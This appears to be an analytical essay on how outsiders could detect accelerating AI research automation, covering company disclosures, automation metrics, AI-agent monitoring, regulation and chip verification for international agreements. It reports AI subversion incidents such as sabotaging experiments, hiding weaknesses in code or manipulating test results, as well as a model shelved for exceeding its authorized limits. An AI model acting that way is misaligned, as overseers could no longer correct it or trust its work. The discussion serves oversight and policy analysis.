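The comparison fits individual algorithms better than whole research programs. A change that halves the computing needed to train a model may take only a few lines, and a company can use it for years without customers being able to identify it. The comparison would also fit better if AI replaced most of a company's researchers, because the group who understood the work might shrink toward the size of Ellis's. The chips, suppliers and electricity bills would remain, but they show only that a company is running AI on a large scale, which everyone already knows.

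A halt in publication can reveal secret work, as it did when Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had stopped appearing. An outsider could look for the same pattern in AI, but it would stand out less now because companies already publish little for ordinary commercial reasons. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as reported by Axios, found that the average score on an index of AI companies' transparency fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, and that the most capable models were now the least transparent. A further drop in disclosure would therefore be weak evidence of a takeoff.

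### What outsiders learned in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is the most precisely dated recent case. An early version became available for internal use at Anthropic on February 24, 2026, a date noted by commenters in a forum thread started by joanv. Outsiders learned of the model 30 days later through the accidental leak. The planned disclosure came on April 7, six weeks after internal use began and 12 days after the leak, when Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026), a long technical description of the model's abilities and risks.

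Anthropic's six weeks is short compared with GPT-4's six months. In the acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculated, software would at first become about 20% more efficient in six weeks. By the seventeenth month, it would become nearly five times as efficient in six weeks, so even a delay as short as Anthropic's could leave outsiders badly out of date.

Anthropic came to use the model "quite broadly", often with more freedom to act and less frequent human involvement than it had given earlier models, according to a passage quoted in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. Stix and colleagues had warned a year earlier that internal systems might get more extensive permissions than public ones. Outsiders could read about Anthropic's practice, but only after it had begun.

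One commenter in the thread also asked whether Mythos should have been in the risk report that Anthropic published on February 24, the day that internal use began. Anthropic's policy said that such reports would cover internal models if the company judged that they posed significant risks beyond those of its public ones. The commenter conceded that the extra risk might not have been clear when Anthropic first deployed the model internally. That is a reasonable defense. Stix and colleagues expect developers to discover much of what a system can do by using it, so even a company acting in good faith may disclose late because it does not know on the first day that it has something important to report.

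Even after announcing the model, Anthropic initially limited access to a little over 40 organizations, to give them a head start in repairing security flaws that the model could find. Axios noted that no regulator had forced the company to do this and that others might not do the same. Safety can be a genuine reason to keep a system off the market, but outsiders may find it hard to distinguish from a wish to keep an advantage. Anthropic's published explanation and the organizations with access gave outsiders some means of checking the company's reasons, but they would have neither for a model they didn't know existed.

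Outsiders learned about OpenAI's unreleased models in other ways in 2026. In July the company described a model built for lengthy tasks that it was already using internally. In September it claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and on October 6 it published 722 mathematical manuscripts from the same unreleased model. The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28, according to Reuters, that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

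| System | Inside the company | What outsiders learned first, and from whom | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic model comparable to ChatGPT | May 2022 | Its existence, from an employee speaking to a journalist in 2023 | At least seven months |
| OpenAI's Voice Engine, which generates speech | Late 2022 | Its existence, from OpenAI in early 2024 | Over a year |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | Its existence and a description, from a leak on March 26 | 30 days |
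| OpenAI's long-horizon model | Before its description in July 2026 | Its internal use, from OpenAI | Unknown |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | By September 2026 | A claimed result, from OpenAI | Unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By September 2026 | The decision to shelve it, from the press | Unknown |

The mathematics manuscripts are unusual because they let outsiders judge a model they can't use. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, so mathematicians can verify those results without trusting OpenAI. OpenAI said the other results could contain errors. The manuscripts are much better evidence of capability than a company's description, but OpenAI decided which work to publish and when, and a model's success in mathematics doesn't show how much it speeds up AI research.

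The most important information about GPT-6.1 Astra concerned a decision, and it came from the press rather than a product launch. A reader following only releases would have seen only that no new model appeared in October. That reader could have concluded that progress had slowed, when in fact the company had a new model and was worried about how it behaved.

These cases can't show how much remains undisclosed, because they include only models that have come to light. The dates are also biased toward short delays. Suppose companies start using ten important models internally in one year, then reveal five after six weeks and the other five after three years. An observer at the end of the following year would know about only the first five and might conclude that companies always disclose within six weeks. Similarly, a list of publicly known cryptographic discoveries in 1990 would have credited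 Diffie, Hellman, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman but omitted Ellis, whose work was still secret.

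## Measuring research automation from inside AI companies

Regular measurements would reduce this bias, because a company that reports the same figures every quarter has less freedom to choose what outsiders hear about. Most of the figures would have to come from the companies. The public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from the Georgetown University policy research center CSET. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks reveal a lot about what AI systems can do, but not how much those systems speed up AI development.

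### What to measure

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and of the consequences. (Chan is also the first author of the paper on intelligence explosions.) Some are tests of AI systems on research tasks, and others come from staff surveys, monitoring software or company accounts. Five of them show how much an outsider can learn from a single figure.

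| Measure | What a rise suggests | What else could cause a rise |
|---|---|---|
| Computing's share of research spending | AI does work that staff used to do | A bigger training run, dearer chips or waste |
| Share of computing that runs AI for the company's own research | More AI agents are doing research | Weak demand from customers, or training that needs less computing |
| Share of researchers' time spent directing and checking AI | Researchers now supervise work they used to do | A change in the company's priorities |
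| Speed-up that staff report | AI has become more useful in research | Enthusiasm for new tools |
| Incidents of AI subverting research or oversight | The company needs to supervise its AI more closely | Better detection, or instructions that the AI misunderstood |

Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year on researchers and $8 billion on computing for research, so that computing's share is 80%. Another $10 billion of computing would raise that share to 90%, whether it went to running automated researchers or to one enormous training run that people designed. An outsider would need the second measure in the table, the split of computing between activities, to tell these cases apart. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research computing that runs its own coding AI is one such figure. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also suggest comparing internal use with use by customers, since both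 grow when a company simply gets bigger.

Tracking how researchers spend their time would be harder, but it would measure their daily work more directly. Software could classify the activity on each researcher's screen. A shift from writing code and designing experiments to prompting AI and reviewing its output would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss any thinking researchers do away from the screen, and many might object to the surveillance.

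Subversion incidents are attempts by an AI system to undermine its overseers, such as by sabotaging an experiment, inserting a hidden weakness into code or manipulating test results. Their number provides little evidence of how fast research is moving, but an increase would mean that automated research needs more supervision than before. A low number is hard to interpret because subversion that escapes detection isn't counted.

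Third parties can estimate a few of the measures without the companies' help. For example, they can use LinkedIn profiles to roughly count a company's researchers. A falling count might suggest that AI is replacing them, but a steady or rising count is only weak evidence that full automation is far off. Until AI can do everything researchers do, it may make the remaining human work more valuable, so a company could keep hiring until shortly before it stopped needing researchers.

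Most of the 14 measures record automation that has already happened, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that the time left to intervene may have shrunk considerably by the time the figures look worrying. Tests of AI on research tasks give earlier notice, but nobody can convert the scores precisely into work done. Companies might also understate their automation for fear of government intervention, while those raising money may be tempted to overstate it.

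### What companies publish

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs, alongside other measurements meant to convey the pace of AI development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, no AI involvement in a task, to level 5, no human involvement. *AI is now building AI* (Raj) describes the two levels that matter most at present. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

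In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

A person still corrects the AI's course and approves what it produces, so the 26% figure doesn't mean that a quarter of Anthropic's research goes on without people. It also doesn't mean that research has become 26% faster. The person's approval may be a weaker safeguard than it appears. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the definition of "leads" doesn't require the person to understand the work.

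The rise may also look steep partly because of the rating scale. If many tasks were already close to the line between levels 3 and 4, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved many of them across it within months. Anthropic also says that its own models made the ratings. They could rate work like their own too generously, or miss the same flaws as the systems they are rating. The direction of change is believable, partly because OpenAI reports something similar using other methods, but the exact percentage is less reliable.

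Anthropic also reported how it supervises this work. About 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000 in total. An agent can overstep its permissions by mistake, so a blocked action isn't necessarily an attempt at subversion. Each week the monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts for further review, and about 50 of them reach a human.

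On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organization was getting 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the total time worked by humans.

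An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so 3.1 of them make about 25 hours, which means OpenAI had roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher at work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends 24 hours on a failed approach still adds three workdays to the total.

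Other figures in the same publication give a better idea of what the agents can't do yet:

- Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.
- High-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of the text that agents produced.
- Each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, when OpenAI began counting, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot.

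Researchers now post fewer questions in an internal channel when their experiments break, apparently because they ask an agent instead. This small change may be the most telling evidence of automation. One team has also stopped holding regular office hours for such problems. Nobody set up the channel to measure automation, so its activity is less likely than a company's chosen statistics to be skewed by the wish to look impressive.

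OpenAI's data also show researchers switching between models, a change nobody could have seen from outside the data center. On August 7, the company restricted work with its GPT-6 Astra model because it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, computing for Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increased use of other models made up for about 85% of the drop. Total computing in the workloads OpenAI analyzed hardly changed.

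METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 collected statements from several companies, and Chan and colleagues quote two of them. OpenAI stated that practically all parts of the company used AI assistance, with agents helping to train, evaluate and secure future models. Google stated that it used AI, to differing degrees, in almost all work that involved code, technical design or research ideas. These statements show that AI is in general use, but they include no figures to compare from year to year, and AI use in "almost all" work could mean anything from light assistance to near-complete automation.

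### Why automation can rise without a faster pace

Anthropic has not found that AI doubled the pace of its progress. It estimated that doubling the pace through staff productivity would require an uplift about ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes and disputes this estimate. The estimate dates from the spring, at the time of Claude Mythos Preview, so it doesn't cover August, when Claude was leading 26% of the work. But OpenAI likewise wrote in September that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of agent use.

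Both statements are compatible with very rapid automation. When a company speeds up one step of a process, the remaining steps take up more of the total time and limit any further gain, which engineers call Amdahl's law. This happened with coding at Anthropic, where Claude wrote so much code that human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

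In a hypothetical ten-week research project, researchers spend four weeks writing code, four running experiments on the company's chips, and two reviewing the results and deciding what to try next. AI then cuts the coding time to almost nothing, but researchers have so much more code to check that the review takes four weeks instead of two. The project now lasts eight weeks, so research is only 25% faster even though AI has taken over work that filled 40% of the original schedule.

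If a better system also takes over the review and the decisions, only the four weeks of experiments remain, and research becomes twice as fast as it was just before. The automated share of the original schedule rises from 40% to 60%, and those 20 points speed up research much more than the first 40 did. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that automating a final human task could dramatically accelerate progress while barely changing the metrics.

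An outsider therefore can't convert an automation figure into a rate of progress without knowing where the bottlenecks are. Even experts disagree widely about how much progress speeds up when researchers work faster. Anthropic's staff reported working about four times as fast with AI, so an uplift ten times larger would be about 40-fold. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guesses that progress would double if researchers worked only about five times as fast, and it believes a model by the AI Futures Project would put the figure at about eight. If Redwood Research is right and the reported fourfold speed-up is real, Anthropic is already close to doubling its pace of progress.

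So either the staff overestimated their speed-up, or the company was closer to an acceleration than its own estimate implied. The first explanation, which Cunningham and colleagues favor, looks more likely. But the dispute shows why a survey alone can't establish whether a takeoff has begun. Companies would also have to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and automated researchers. Chan and colleagues list this breakdown among the data needed to estimate the returns to research effort.

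### What outsiders can measure for themselves

People without inside data can at least check whether new models are improving faster than before. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Models that don't reason at length before answering have improved by only 6 points a year. A software takeoff should eventually make the best score rise faster.

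The bend would take time to recognize. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5, about 3 points wide. If the pace suddenly doubled to 28 points a year, it would take almost three months for the best model to score 3 points above the old trend. Outsiders would also have to wait for the company to release the model or share it with testers, and a company could hold its best model back for longer than those three months.

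Claude Mythos Preview gave outsiders practice in judging a possible takeoff. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, argued that Anthropic had made more than eight months of ordinary progress on the index in two months, and asked whether a faster trend had begun. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked at several indicators and called an upward curve in benchmark results the clearest possible signal. But he cautioned that one striking result might reflect an unusually large increase in training computing that the company couldn't sustain. By September, the industry's best scores were still following the 14-point trend. One company's jump had looked much like the start of a takeoff, and outsiders needed several more months of releases to judge it.

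A more basic problem with measuring task length is that the current tasks are too short to distinguish the most capable models. METR estimates the length of tasks an AI system can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. It found that Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR's current tasks can measure. A better model would also score "at least 16 hours", so until METR adds longer tasks, its estimates can't track progress in the range where outsiders most need them.

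Chip rental prices can provide evidence of faster software progress without any model testing. If algorithms improve much faster than the chip supply grows, each chip can do more valuable work, and companies should be willing to pay more to rent one. Todd thought the price of computing might be rising in this way. He also noted that industry revenue seemed to be accelerating because of Anthropic, but that this might end now that Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI. An investment boom and late chip deliveries also raise rental prices, so a price rise alone is fairly weak evidence of faster software progress.

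These proxies are late and imprecise, but companies can't edit them as they can their own figures. They are most useful in combination with inside data. If a company reported that AI led 60% of its research while its new models stayed on the old trend, the most likely explanations would be a remaining bottleneck, an index that overstated AI's role, or better models it hadn't released. An evaluator with access to the company could find out which explanation was right.

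### Outside evaluators

METR has already shown that an outside check can be useful. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, partly because its model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

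Sixteen people is a very small sample for such a conclusion. Even if Anthropic had drawn them at random and all 16 had judged the model incapable, up to 17% of the whole staff could still have disagreed (at 95% confidence). Those few dissenters might be the people who had learned to use the model best.

METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that came after the original report, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It recommended a bigger survey with differently framed questions and more detailed answers, and other indicators that would give earlier notice.

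The absence of public reports is decent evidence about Opus 4.6, because Anthropic had released the model and many people had tried to get as much out of it as they could. The same absence would be almost no evidence about a model that only the company's staff could use, so an evaluator of such a model would have to be inside the company.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting independent evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. A few days later, Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic planned to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of employees. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics, among other tasks. These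 were still plans at the time, and their value depends on details such as who chooses the evaluators, what they may publish and whether the company can dismiss them.

This access would go well beyond an ordinary evaluation. One existing standard for outside evaluators covers access to AI systems, data and documents, but Bodkin and colleagues note that it doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who build the systems. An embedded evaluator could have people re-rate a sample of the tasks that Claude rated and compare the results. The evaluator could also ask why a team's number of experiments had doubled. Neither check would require publishing anything commercially sensitive.

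### What the law requires

Companies that publish figures voluntarily can stop whenever the figures become embarrassing or useful to a competitor. Sarma and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, in which each company is reluctant to measure and share its automation unless the others do the same. OpenAI itself wants the law to require AI companies to publicly track how far AI has taken over its own improvement. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for mandatory safety rules as well as a voluntary slowdown, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

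California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from their own internal use of those models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests, so the state might learn something that the public doesn't.

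However, the duty concerns catastrophic risk, which the law defines by outcomes such as a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. A tenfold speedup in research is not in itself such a risk, so a developer could fully comply with SB 53 without telling California what share of its research AI performs.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. These reports could reveal serious cases of subversion, but the requirement doesn't cover a software loop that runs without causing an incident, however fast it runs.

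The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to assess severe risks, including loss of control, throughout a model's life. But the duties in the act apply to models on the European market. The act's preamble excludes a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this exclusion covers an automated researcher, since it helps build the company's products but is not part of them.

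*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies three gaps in the American and European rules of 2025. It is often unclear whether the rules cover systems that a company uses only internally. Compliance checks examine a system at one moment, but the company keeps changing it. Regulators also know much less than the company about what is happening inside it. The second gap matters a great deal for research automation because Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it in six months.

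Chan and colleagues would place the strictest reporting duties on companies whose AI is best at AI research. Some data would be too sensitive to publish, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies could tell governments confidentially how they split their computing, what share of spending goes to computing, and how many subversion incidents occur. Governments might receive these figures only as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could conceal an acceleration at one company. If five companies did equal amounts of automated research and one doubled its amount while the others did not change, the total would rise by only 20%.

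Information could also reach a government through employees. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the EU, general whistleblowing rules cover breaches of the AI Act.

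These protections are poorly suited to employees who see signs of a takeoff. An engineer who notices that a month of research now takes a week has not necessarily seen a danger of the kind SB 53 describes, and accelerating research breaks no law. She may also be outside the protected group, because her job is to train models, not to manage their risks. A legal duty to report the pace of research would also help, because an employee who exposed false figures in a company's reports to the state would be reporting a violation.

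### Figures without limits

Bodkin and colleagues observed in October 2026 that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had proposed thresholds at which its published metrics would trigger limits. Claude's share could rise from 26% to 50% without obliging Anthropic to do anything, although Sarma and colleagues say planners should revise their assumptions at 50%.

The companies' safety policies set a different kind of threshold. Anthropic's refers to compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. OpenAI's "High" level covers models that help its researchers, relative to how they worked in 2024, as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. These thresholds describe effects, and nobody has established which values of the published metrics would correspond to them. If OpenAI's figure rose from 3.1 agent-workdays to 10, an evaluator couldn't tell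 from that alone whether the company had crossed its own threshold.

Choosing a good threshold is hard. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, one of whom argued that red lines become less relevant to the abstract risk of an intelligence explosion as they become more concrete. For example, a 50% limit on the share of work that Claude leads would be easy to check, but Anthropic could stay under it by having people give slightly more detailed instructions, without slowing its research.

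Bodkin and colleagues propose a limit based on human understanding instead. Independent auditors inside a company would pick an important piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. If nobody could explain an essential part, the company would have to pause that research and hold back any release that depended on it until somebody could. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything.

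The need for comprehension audits seems real. One OpenAI researcher they quote wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore, and an Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to". An audit would also slow research somewhat, since people can absorb only so much new work in a week. But auditors would examine only a sample, and the test measures understanding, not speed. A company with a few exceptionally able researchers might pass every audit while its progress accelerated tenfold.

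## What an international agreement could verify

A government can legally require its own AI companies to admit auditors, but it has to negotiate for access to a rival country's companies. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they can't check that others are doing the same, because limiting it alone could put them at a disadvantage.

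How well a state could check depends on what the other side has promised:

- Not to build or keep computing sites that it hasn't declared. Inspectors have to find buildings and chips that somebody may be hiding.
- Not to use chips in forbidden ways, such as training a model above an agreed size. Inspectors know where the chips are, but have to establish what the chips have been computing.
- Not to pursue certain research, such as work that helps AI improve itself. Inspectors have to learn what people and AI systems are trying to discover.

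A software loop could run on declared chips, stay within every limit on training, and violate only the promise about research.

### Undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the size of the smallest data center that outsiders could detect. An undisguised site with 10,000 H100-equivalents is mostly detectable, chiefly from satellite images. It draws about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters, but usually needs an array of cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so an array of towers beside such a small building looks unusual.

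Detection becomes much harder below that size. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100 the site has no distinctive outward sign. Electricity records are also less useful, because a site with 100 H100-equivalents uses about as much power as a mid-size commercial customer, and there are millions of those.

The 10-megawatt figure rests heavily on one small test. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published a program that tries to tell data centers from other buildings. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's real limit could be anywhere in that range. Even for the smallest sites, four misses out of four are compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 50% (at 95%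 confidence).

A search of a whole country would also produce false alarms. If a program wrongly flagged one in every thousand ordinary buildings, a search of a million buildings would leave inspectors with 1,000 false alarms to rule out. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a more determined search might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have methods that don't appear in public research.

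All of this assumes that owners aren't trying to hide their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. Their rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster comes from the 4.5 million H100-equivalents that public data didn't link to a specific company. They expect that investigators could trace many of these, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. The unaccounted-for chips would not be evidence that a hidden cluster exists.

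### Missing chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes focusing on chips because buildings can be hard to find. Inspectors could immediately start visiting declared data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. They would supervise new chips in the same way from the time the chips left the few plants that can make them. If this worked, states would need to search for hidden computing power only once, when the agreement started, because no new chips could reach a hidden site afterward.

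American export controls offer some evidence of how well chip tracking works when one side doesn't cooperate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power and 3% of the world's. That is enough for 66 sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

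Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first began with indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Two cases make up almost 90% of that total. Most of the allegations have not been proven in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China. The biggest unknown is how much smuggling went undetected. Epoch AI assumed that authorities and journalists had detected between 10% and 80% of all smuggling. If they detected 300,000 H100-equivalents, the total would be 3 million at a 10% detection rate and 375,000 at 80%, before adjusting for false allegations and chips that never arrived.

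The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the volume each might sell. Its median was 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the first method. The similarity of these results is mildly reassuring, but less so than if the methods were fully independent, because some of the same cases inform both.

Smuggled chips could be in ordinary data centers, because reselling them is legal in China. An agreement that both governments enforced could close that market, so fewer chips should go missing than under export controls. But sellers' records don't show where hundreds of thousands of existing chips are, and inspectors would depend on the Chinese government to help find them.

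### What known chips have been doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can audit how the chips are used. Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator declares jobs that account for 7 million of these. Inspectors rerun a sample of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust and check that the results match. They also use power meters to check whether the site's total activity fits the declaration. The remaining 200,000 chip-hours have to be too few for a forbidden training run, and inspectors have to keep a running total in case small gaps add up to enough for one.

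Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle establish compliance on its own. Their proposal covers uses of thousands of chips for several months and draws on 18 expert interviews and earlier research.

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what each chip does, for confidential analysis | Both sides must trust the suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
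| Network taps | Compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Use measurements such as power draw to check that declared work adds up | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programs | Let staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
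| Interviews | Reveal inconsistencies between accounts | Depends on whether staff can lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Gather evidence from informants, networks and communications | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Using several layers could make a violation very hard to hide. If each of the six layers independently had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, only one violation in 64 would escape them all. But Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the first three layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. The other three, whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence, are closer to ready. Under the same assumptions, one violation in eight would escape those three.

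Those three layers are also less independent than they look, because they all rely partly on people who know about the violation. If a project involves only a small, loyal group, all three could fail together. In the worst case, three layers would be no better than one, and the chance of missing a violation would rise from one in eight to one in two. Automating AI research makes this more likely, because projects could then need fewer people.

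*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require special-purpose hardware in the data centers and a separate data center, verified by both sides, that can analyze records without exposing secrets. Scher and Thiergart thought developers could probably design and test one suitable device in under two years and add it to existing chips, but that most of the approaches they reviewed would need years of research.

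Physical inspection can replace some of this technology, if governments allow it. Scher and Thiergart describe a limit on the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. They could still be used to generate text on request, but not to train a large model efficiently alongside thousands of other chips. Inspectors could enforce this limit without seeing the operator's code.

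Such a limit would do much less against a software loop. Automated researchers are models that read and write text, so they could work within a group of 128 chips and run small experiments there. Whether this could sustain a loop depends on how much AI research needs large experiments, which is unresolved. If it needs them, a limit on training would slow the loop as well. If it doesn't, inspectors would have to go beyond checking how chips are used and check what research the AI is being asked to do.

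### A promise about research

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario meant to include all three promises. It is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down shortly before AI would fully automate AI research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

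Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, outlines the agreement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move them to data centers that the other side can inspect. He reports that the authors expect to trace 98.5% of existing chips. The authors put the chance that Plan A or something like it happens at 5–20%. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the plan, put the cost of verification at single-digit billions of dollars for the initial hardware, plus 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data center.

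Chips that inspectors don't find could supply a covert project, meaning AI development hidden from the other parties. The plan considers a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal. It estimates, with 80% confidence, that such an effort could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that the American government carries out its side well.

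The covert project would have a small share of a very large stock of computing power, but the median estimate is still about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of discovery. That is nearly as much as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. According to Alexander, the authors calculate that the project would still need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage if its algorithms improved slowly.

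Plan A therefore limits research as well as chips. Its main tool is "total research transparency", which requires companies to let outsiders see their training code, experimental results and model designs. Governments can then agree to ban techniques that look dangerous. Outsiders could also run the same experiments as a company's own researchers. Trained models and customers' data would remain protected.

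Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues for this openness on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Evaluators currently have to know what to look for before they ask. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR had to show that each question was clearly connected to the risk of AI acting against its developers' wishes. It could ask whether a company used a particular kind of model design, but could not ask for a detailed description of how the company trained its models. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and companies could remove whatever they chose. For months, only a few METR employees could discuss all the evidence.

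Cotra writes that full transparency would make it almost trivial to check whether companies were following a rule, because outsiders could look for themselves. Rules would not have to cover every special case in advance, since experts at competing companies would notice when somebody broke their spirit. She admits that the drawbacks would be enormous, because companies would lose most of the value of their trade secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She expects the world will probably have to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors.

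Her argument is strong for research at declared companies but weaker for a covert project, whose researchers could read everything others published while publishing nothing themselves. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant proposed the opposite policy, which would strictly limit who may learn about advances and station inspectors from each country in the other's laboratories. A second participant answered that the American and Chinese governments, the parties best able to run covert projects, would still know about any breakthrough. Kokotajlo objected that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

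Publishing research might also slow it down, because a company gains less from an idea that its competitors can copy. But academics publish for recognition, and the chance to publish helps companies recruit them. One of the plan's authors has since accepted that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulators rather than transparency.

Another participant doubted that regulators could manage it. He imagined an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about making its model more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the method also makes the model smarter. The American regulator's 200 staff are also dealing with complaints about bias and damage to marine life. By the time they raise the matter, companies in Europe and the United States have probably copied the method. Months later, a test suggests that it makes models more inclined to scheme, and the president has to persuade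 other leaders to abandon something everyone already uses. The participant thought that such rules could slow progress by at most a factor of two, and that governments would be much better at controlling chips and factories.

The story is invented, but the difficulty it illustrates seems real. An inspector can count chips without understanding them, while a regulator who wants to ban a technique has to recognize it and then persuade others that it matters. Automated research would give regulators more techniques to assess. The participant acknowledged that AI could help with the assessment, but he doubted that it would fix the slowness of government agencies.

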